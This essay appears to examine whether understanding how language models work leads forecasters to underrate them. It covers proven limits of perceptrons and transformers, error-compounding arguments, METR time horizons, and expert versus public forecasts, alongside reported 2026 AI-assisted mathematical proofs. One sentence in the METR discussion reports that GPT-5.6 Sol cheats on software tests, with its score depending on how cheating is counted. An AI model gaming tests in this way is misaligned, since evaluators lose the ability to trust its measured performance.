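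Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. The formulas look almost the same, but for large matrices there are fast ways to calculate the determinant, and researchers had suspected since the late 1970s that there are none for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bound in Anthropic's proof. Calculating the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes at least

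exp(c × (ln n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications for some constant c above zero. Any polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k × ln n), and (ln n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × ln n however large k is. No polynomial number of steps is enough.

### Scoring the claims about performance

Given these results, Bender and colleagues' claim about linguistic form was wrong unless proving the Riemann hypothesis counts as a task that a system can approach by manipulating form. There is a good case that it does count, because Lean checks proofs by formal rules without regard to what the symbols mean. But in that case the claim rules out hardly any task that people can set in writing, so nobody could have used it to forecast what models would fail to do.

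Defenders of the paper could reply that its argument, like Bender and Koller's, was about systems trained to predict strings of text, whereas Claude has also had post-training and worked with a proof checker. This is a fair reading, but it means we can learn little from the argument about the systems most people now use.

"Haphazardly stitching together" suggests a process that goes wrong in long arguments. If a model wrote each line of a proof independently and got 99.99% of them right, the chance of 17 million correct lines would be less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰. Lean greatly improves the odds, because it rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. But Lean can only fill in routine steps, not come up with the strategy of a proof, so it makes haphazard work safe to use without making it likely to complete such a long proof.

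The claim that models contribute no new ideas has also predicted poorly. The solution to Erdős's problem was not already in the literature. Every theorem that a human mathematician proves follows logically from existing facts, so that alone would not make the solution unoriginal. Aaronson reports that in November 2026 three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network, a problem on which Moshkovitz had spent about two years. They wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified. By most standards this was also an appropriate use of AI, since experts checked the answer and took responsibility for it.

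Claude's share of the credit for the Riemann proof is less clear. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks current AI could not have achieved it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and it depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Human guidance explains less of the October results. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

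Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he sees as a special-purpose use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. The comparison fits Lean and Mathlib, which are useful mainly for mathematics. It fits Claude badly, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude models also write poems and computer programs.

Marcus has a stronger point about where progress comes fastest. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and the results so far fit. This prediction uses a relevant detail of the mechanism. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can reward a correct proof much more reliably than a wise business decision. The same reasoning is a reason to expect rapid progress in any other task with a reliable test that is easy to run.

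Marcus's dated forecasts are still open. The Riemann proof does not settle his forecast about converting proofs, because Claude wrote its own proof rather than translating arbitrary ones from the literature. Some of OpenAI's October results came without Lean versions. Whether the forecast holds depends heavily on how "arbitrary" is interpreted. For a prediction-market question on the forecast, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, success on 75% of that year's mathematical preprints would be enough, but Marcus could reasonably insist on more.

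De Toffoli and Duede respond by changing the definition of a proof. They argue that it has to be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight, so AI has not really proved these theorems. They have a point, since nobody has read all 17 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proof, remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett reports. But we now know that it is true, which we did not know in October. The objection also won't apply to every AI proof. Experts had already worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, before Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared in October.

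In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson is impatient with critics who change their standards after AI meets them. He describes a "shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does some further thing. This combines the AI effect with a forecast, and writing down the further thing with a date, as Marcus did, keeps critics from changing the forecast later.

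### Optimists were wrong too

Knowing that "just X" arguments had failed did not make other people's forecasts accurate. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist around the end of 2025. He based this on the amount of computing hardware coming online, which he thought was growing tenfold roughly every six to nine months. Marcus rejected the prediction in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* and offered to bet against it. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025, so Marcus was right.

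Forecasters can underrate a system without relying on a philosophical argument about what it "just" does. The Riemann proof surprised some people who were not sceptics about language models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the problem was solved, forecasters still expected it to last until 2035.

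| Made | Claim | About | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller: no pure language model will complete "Three plus five equals" | Performance | Wrong |
| 2021 | Bender and colleagues: models do not understand language | Meaning | Performance cannot settle it |
| 2021 | Bender and colleagues: models succeed only where manipulating form is enough | Performance | Wrong, or too vague to exclude much |
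| 2021 | Bender and colleagues: models repeat prejudices in their training text | Performance | Right about the models they discussed |
| 2022 | Marcus and Wadhwa: the bet that AI in 2029 will fail at tasks such as converting arbitrary proofs | Performance | Not yet due |
| 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Performance | Wrong |
| 2024 | Marcus: verification will help mathematics more than other fields | Performance | Right so far |

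The table is too small and selective to show whether sceptics or optimists forecast better. The two successful claims both relied on facts beyond next-token prediction. Bender and colleagues' warning about prejudice depended on what was in the training text, and Marcus's point about verification depended on what a computer can check. A model would still predict the next token if its training text were unbiased and mathematics were impossible to check.

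### Tao's "artificial general cleverness"

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, has combined a deflationary view of how AI works with a high opinion of what it can do. His opinion of the models' performance rose as he used them. In September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), he said that working with one on difficult problems felt like advising a mediocre student. By early 2026 he was regularly using ChatGPT to produce code and images for his research.

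In December 2025 Tao wrote on Mastodon that he doubted "genuine" artificial general intelligence was within reach of current tools. He thought something weaker was becoming real, which he called "artificial general cleverness", meaning the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat improvised methods. These methods might involve chance, brute force or tricks from the training data, so he would not call them true intelligence. But they could work on an increasingly wide range of tasks, particularly when strict verification filtered out the failures, and at scales beyond those individual people could manage.

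Tao found the combination useful and impressive but also "fundamentally unsatisfying and disappointing". He compared it to a clever magic trick, where awe can fade or turn into technical respect once you learn how it was done. Weizenbaum had expected people who read how ELIZA worked to feel the same way. His explanation also gave them good reason to expect less of ELIZA, whereas Tao kept his disappointment separate from his estimate of what the tools could do. Tao explained the disappointment by arguing that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people, so we take one as a sign of the other, but that the two are much less closely connected in AI.

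His emphasis on verification held up well in 2026, when proof checkers let mathematicians accept results that nobody yet understood. In *Terence Tao*, an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless and that checking and evaluating them had become the bottleneck. He also thought that people would have to rethink which tasks require intelligence.

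The magic trick is an imperfect comparison for the Riemann proof. A magician can show the audience where the coin went, but Anthropic's researchers can't yet fully explain how Claude finds its steps, and mathematicians are only starting to work out why those steps lead to the theorem. Someone disappointed by the proof because it came from a next-token predictor has learned how the developers trained the model, which is a small part of the explanation.

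## When does knowing the mechanism reveal a real limit?

Some facts about how a machine works limit what it can do, and mathematicians have proved a few of those limits. But a proof covers only machines that fit its premises, and engineers keep changing the machines. Someone who knows about a proven limit can therefore underrate a newer system by applying the limit where the premises no longer hold.

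### What one layer cannot compute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published the first model of a *perceptron* in 1957. In its simplest form, a perceptron is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it outputs 1 exactly when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

*Exclusive-or* is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To compute it, a perceptron would have to meet one condition for each possible pair of inputs:

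| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

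Adding another layer removes the problem. One neuron fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, which means at least one input is 1, and another fires when the sum exceeds 1.5, which means both are. A third neuron that fires when the first does but the second doesn't computes exclusive-or.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The machines they studied had a layer of fixed detectors, each covering part of an image, and one trainable neuron that combined their outputs using learned weights. They showed that such a machine can't determine whether the number of black pixels is odd or even unless at least one detector covers the whole image. Exclusive-or is the same problem with two pixels.

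These theorems are still true, but they don't cover networks with several trainable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to such networks would be sterile, and they called testing this judgment an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and it helped discourage American funding agencies from supporting the research. Their judgment probably seemed more credible because it came in a book of proofs.

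Multilayer networks lacked a good way to train their inner layers. *Backpropagation*, which became popular in the 1980s, solved this problem. It requires neurons with a smooth response instead of an all-or-nothing threshold, so that a program can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Developers still use it to train language models.

### Answering at once and writing out the steps

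A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it answers a question immediately, a longer question doesn't get more of them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve when its gates are threshold units, much like perceptrons. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer.

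Suppose somebody arranges five different cups in a row and reads out a long list of swaps. A person can find the final order by updating the arrangement after each swap. A machine could save time by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes 13 rounds for 5,000 swaps. But longer lists still take more rounds, and a model has a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve this problem for lists of every length.

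That conclusion depends on four premises. The transformer must answer without writing anything first. It must store its numbers in a limited number of digits, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking the cups must lie outside TC⁰, which follows from a standard conjecture. And "solving" the problem must mean being right about every list, however long. So the theorem doesn't give the length at which any particular model will start to fail.

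Merrill and Sabharwal then asked what happens when the transformer can write intermediate tokens and read them back. Each token can record the current state, as a person might jot down the order of the cups, so the machine is no longer restricted to one pass through its layers. What it gains depends on how many steps it writes for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
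| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which excludes tracking the cups |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, but it still can't always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Track the cups, or simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states |
| About n² | Solve the one-way street problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

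The negative entries depend on standard conjectures. The positive ones assume slight changes to the usual design and an idealised form of attention, in which each head spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. The benefit of writing out steps does not depend entirely on their assumptions, though. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Li and colleagues, who used finite precision and also found that a chain of thought lets a transformer with few layers solve inherently serial problems.

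Five months after Merrill and Sabharwal released their paper, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun listed "a constant number of computational steps between input and output" among the weaknesses of language models in his slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). The number is constant for each token, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering goes through its layers 10,000 times.

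In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then had them look up a series of words and keep a running total. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do even four of these steps in one turn. R1, the version of it that reasons before answering, could do more than 100. Adding up a list is within TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's failure, which shows that trained models can fall well short of what their architecture allows.

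Models can also get closer to the limit without breaking any theorem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 had reached that level on four. Anyone who used the TC⁰ result to predict models' scores on tests of ordinary length would have missed this improvement.

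### Does every token risk ruining the answer?

LeCun's lecture also included a simple calculation that many people have repeated. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
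| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer is only about 0.00004. LeCun concluded that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an interview the same year (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he acknowledged that treating the errors as independent was "a very strong assumption". He also argued more broadly that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask but can never cover the enormous number of other possible prompts. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still presenting the calculation in September 2025, after reasoning models had become common.

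The algebra in the exponential error-compounding argument is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the argument's assumptions: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. He proposes comparing this model with one in which the system can recover from errors.

Suppose a system that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. In the long run, as many systems must leave the track as return to it. If s is the share on track, then s × e = (1 − s) × r, which gives

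s = r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, s is about 0.91. After 1,000 steps, the chance of being on track is 91% instead of 0.004%, and the chance stays there however long the answer gets. This is only an illustration, since Miranda has not yet published measurements of r. But models do correct themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that, in transcripts of failed attempts, newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

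Whether an error can be repaired also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that if the output must match a given text exactly, a single wrong token makes it fail. In most language tasks, an unexpected token matters only if it commits the model to a wrong meaning that it can't correct later, so writing "large" instead of "big" does no harm.

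In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong. They cite research in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended much on distant context, and argue that most of the risk lies in these key tokens. If 90 of an answer's 1,000 tokens have an error rate of 1% and the rest are safe, the answer is right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 have that error rate. But if 9% of the tokens are still risky in an answer of 10,000 tokens, it is right only 0.01% of the time. The argument therefore works for long answers only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, but say nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

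### How models fail on long tasks

Errors are not independent, which can make results worse as well as better. In one of Sinha's experiments, models had to add one number to a total each turn and answer directly. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant accuracy of 99%, a model would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

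To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes it contained, the more new mistakes the models made at turn 100. A system that has learned to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of errors with another error. This weakness is real, and one could have expected it from the training objective. Larger models didn't overcome it, but models that reasoned before answering did. The reasoning version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432.

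Sinha and colleagues also show that LeCun's formula has a hopeful side. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with an even chance of success is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

A per-step accuracy of 99% allows a task of 69 steps, 99.9% allows 693 and 99.99% allows 6,931. Each improvement would look tiny on a test of single steps, yet it makes the achievable task ten times longer. The formula limits task length only if someone also shows that the error rate can't fall.

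Success often does decline with task length roughly as LeCun described. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyzes more than 10,000 attempts at tasks of varying length. A constant risk of failure per step fitted the results best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, the success rate typically stayed high up to some length and then dropped suddenly. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

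The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents might face a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need, like a radioactive atom's constant risk of decay. If so, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues had found that the tasks must be shorter, between a sixth and a quarter as long as the time horizon.

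Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks are easy. It will complete 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first, although the risk is constant within every task.

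Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had been a coin toss, all six results for a task would have matched only 3% of the time. An agent's failures therefore depend heavily on which task it faces, and not just on how many chances it has had to make a mistake. Zhao's own analysis of repeated runs hints that the risk of failure may rise during a task for some models, but this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

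METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Nine months later, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the risk of failure per minute is constant within a task, that risk was a seventh or less of what it had been for GPT-5. METR can't measure much further with these tasks, because only five of the 228 are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The result of the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) depended heavily on how evaluators treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

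Models trained to reason and given tools and proof checkers still write one token at a time, which is the property LeCun blamed. That weakens a defense his supporters could offer, that the training and tools amount to the major redesign he asked for. His slides also listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things that models that write this way are not good for.

### Ciphers and probable sentences

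McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued more carefully from the training objective, and with more success. In *Embers of Autoregression*, they reasoned that a system trained to predict text should be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

They tested this with ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "stay" into "fgnl". The decoding rule is the same whatever the message says. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the decoded text was a probable sequence of words, and only 13% when it was improbable.

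Suppose a model's decoding of the letters favours the right sentence over a certain wrong one by 10 to 1. If the right sentence is also ten times as common in ordinary text, the combined odds are 100 to 1 in its favour. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common, the odds are 10 to 1 against the right one. If the model instead decodes each letter separately and writes it down, the evidence might favour the right sentence by 10,000 to 1. The combined odds would then still favour it by 100 to 1, even when the wrong sentence is 100 times as common. Written reasoning should therefore reduce the effect of how common a sentence is, although some of it may remain wherever the decoding is uncertain.

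McCoy and colleagues found this pattern when they tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 2024. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it was still more accurate and used fewer tokens when the answer was probable text. Predicting text was no longer all that o1 had been trained to do, but it was still part of the training, and part of the effect remained. By the same reasoning, the effect should disappear when a model writes a short program to decode the message and copies out the result, because the program shifts letters the same way whether or not the sentence is common.

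This argument resembles Pfungst's account of Clever Hans more than it resembles a "just X" argument. The claim "It only predicts text, so it can't decode ciphers" would have been wrong about half the probable messages, while "It can decode ciphers" would have led people to expect equal success with probable and improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues predicted a difference that neither view would have led anyone to look for. Knowing the mechanism didn't make them dismissive either, since they wrote that once we fully recognise that these models are statistical next-word predictors, it becomes remarkable that they can do rot-13 at all.

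### What makes a limit hold

A sound claim about a limit has to name the task the system can't do. Examples include computing exclusive-or, tracking five cups through any list of swaps, and recognising that MYCIN's cholera patient would die before the drug worked. LeCun's claim that language models are "doomed" doesn't name a task, and his formula can't supply one without an error rate and an output length.

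The claim also has to specify the system, including how many steps it may write and which tools it may use. "Transformers can't track the cups" is misleading without the words "if they answer immediately". People who applied Minsky and Papert's theorems to every neural network left out a similar condition.

The premises behind a limit also have to hold after the changes that developers are likely to make. Developers can fairly easily add layers, written steps, proof checkers and new kinds of training, so a limit that depends on the absence of any of these may not last long. It can still help developers see what to change. The exclusive-or proof shows that they need to add a layer, and Merrill and Sabharwal's results indicate roughly how many written steps a problem may require.

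Finally, the claim has to be testable on real systems. Ken Thompson did this for chess when he measured how much searching an extra ply improved a program's play, instead of arguing about what search could achieve.

Marcus's point about verification implies that models trained with reinforcement learning should improve more slowly at tasks that require judgement. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included such tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

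This claim is specific about the tasks and the kind of training that makes them difficult, and it is a prediction of slow progress, not permanent failure. Its weak point is the premise about training, because developers may find better ways to reward good judgement, perhaps by using experts' ratings. METR can give each new model the same tasks and see whether the gap closes.

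## Do people who know more about AI forecast its progress too low?

On most forecasts about language models that can now be checked, people who knew more about AI expected more progress than outsiders and were more accurate, although they usually still expected too little. If learning how AI works made people underrate it, AI researchers should instead have expected less progress than the public and made worse forecasts.

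### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and makes forecasts himself, found that the general public and *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

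These are some of the questions he scored. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
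| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, and most people's were even lower. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

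He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread what a rising benchmark score implied. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects two more points each year will predict 10% three years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a 2025 study, fitted S-curves instead, which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as a score approaches its maximum.

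Neither mistake is a "just X" argument. Todd corrected both by the end of 2025 without learning anything new about how language models work, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

The questions in the table are also less independent than they look. If AI improves faster than people expect, it will exceed their forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue together, so five misses in the same direction are closer to one large miss than to five separate ones. Todd's ranking of the groups could change if progress slowed, because the groups that expected the most progress would then be the least accurate.

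His verdict on company leaders depends on how one scores their forecasts. He says that anyone who took what the leaders expected within six months and allowed six to 18 months for it would have done pretty well. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades well-known predictions as hits or misses. By August 2026 it had settled five, and four were misses, including Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human. In the other three, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The website picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than average, and it gives no credit to a forecast that comes true a year late.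 But Hinton helped develop the methods used to train neural networks, and his forecast was far too high.

### A forecasting tournament and an expert panel

A better comparison would ask different groups the same questions before anybody knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects including AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their forecasts.

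One question was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, by 2025. The institute later reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the standard with 35 points out of 42.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*:

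B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both much worse than the 0.25 that an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored. But the experts had given the actual result nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters had.

A single surprising event is weak evidence, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But the experts also did better than the superforecasters across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad. On average, they gave about a 25% chance to what happened, while superforecasters gave it about 10%.

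The experts in the tournament were an unusual group. About four in ten had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider advanced AI one of the world's most important problems, and the experts may have expected faster progress because of the people they talked to.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025 and includes Todd, allows a more useful comparison. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and people who work on policy. The institute reported in its first results that these experts expected much faster progress than the public did, but slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. It found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert.

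That last result helps test whether knowing the mechanism lowers forecasts. Computer scientists presumably know more than economists about how a language model works, and both groups follow AI closely enough that the institute invited them. If knowing the mechanism made people much more dismissive, the computer scientists should have forecast less progress than the economists. The test is imperfect because an economist who joins a panel on AI may have learned a good deal about how it works.

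### What researchers expected

In a larger survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Researchers had probably seen what these models could do, but they had not learned in that year that language models worked differently from how they had thought.

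The dates from such surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. The 2023 survey gave a date of 2047 when it asked about automating every task, but 2116 when it asked about fully automating every occupation. The two questions differ in meaning, but that difference is hard to accept as an explanation for a 69-year gap. In the group's 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at all tasks in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences and presumably knew much the same about neural networks, so people with similar knowledge of how AI works can still disagree widely about how far it will go.

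Researchers also underrated AI badly on at least one question. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI released its model's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

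One can estimate how surprised the median researcher should have been. If 2054 means a 50% chance within about 30 years, and the chance was the same every year, then the probability of a solution within two years was

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

A researcher who expected progress to speed up would have put even less of the probability in the first two years. Todd, who had followed AI closely and expected fast progress, gave such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. It is reasonable to suspect this of a system trained on existing text, and the suspicion resembles the "just X" argument that models only recombine what they have read. But Todd does not say he got this view from thinking about next-token prediction, and he could have formed it by watching earlier models fail. Eric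 Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Why the groups are hard to compare

People who expect AI to be powerful have more reason to become AI researchers, so experts might forecast faster progress than outsiders do, even if learning how AI works made each of them more sceptical.

Suppose outsiders give some achievement a 20% chance. Those who go on to become researchers start at 45%, and their training lowers this to 35%. A survey would then find that researchers are 15 points higher than the public:

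observed difference = difference at the start + effect of learning

+15 = +25 − 10

In this example, learning the mechanism lowers everyone's forecast by 10 points, but experts are still more optimistic in the survey. Selection could also work the other way, if people who doubt that AI will progress much go into research to fix its faults. Nobody has measured how much the groups in these studies differed at the start.

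Company leaders have two further reasons to forecast high. They benefit when investors and potential employees believe that their products will soon be far better, which makes their statements less trustworthy. They are also better informed, because they see models months before the public does. When a leader says that AI will pass some test within a year, the leader may be promoting the company, or an unreleased model may have already passed the test.

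Experts also have several kinds of knowledge. A researcher may know how training works, what current models can do, how fast they have improved and what the next models will cost. Any of these except the first could explain why experts forecast better than the public. AI literacy also combines different kinds of knowledge, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that people with more of it rate AI as more capable. Superforecasters may know how to combine evidence and estimate probabilities, but that was not enough for them to match the AI experts on the tournament's benchmarks.

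The comparisons are good evidence against the idea that expertise generally lowers forecasts of AI progress. If knowing how AI works strongly lowered forecasts, something else about experts would have to outweigh that effect repeatedly. But the comparisons don't show how the thought "it only predicts the next word" affects one person's forecast. Without that thought, a researcher might have given the Olympiad gold medal a 20% chance instead of 8.6%, and we couldn't tell from the published forecasts.

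### Experts who changed their minds

Records of people changing their minds avoid some of these problems, because they compare the same person's earlier and later views. Douglas Hofstadter, who made the 1979 forecast about chess programs mentioned earlier, gave the clearest account of such a change. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist about nonsensical questions that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. He concluded that the model had no idea how little it understood.

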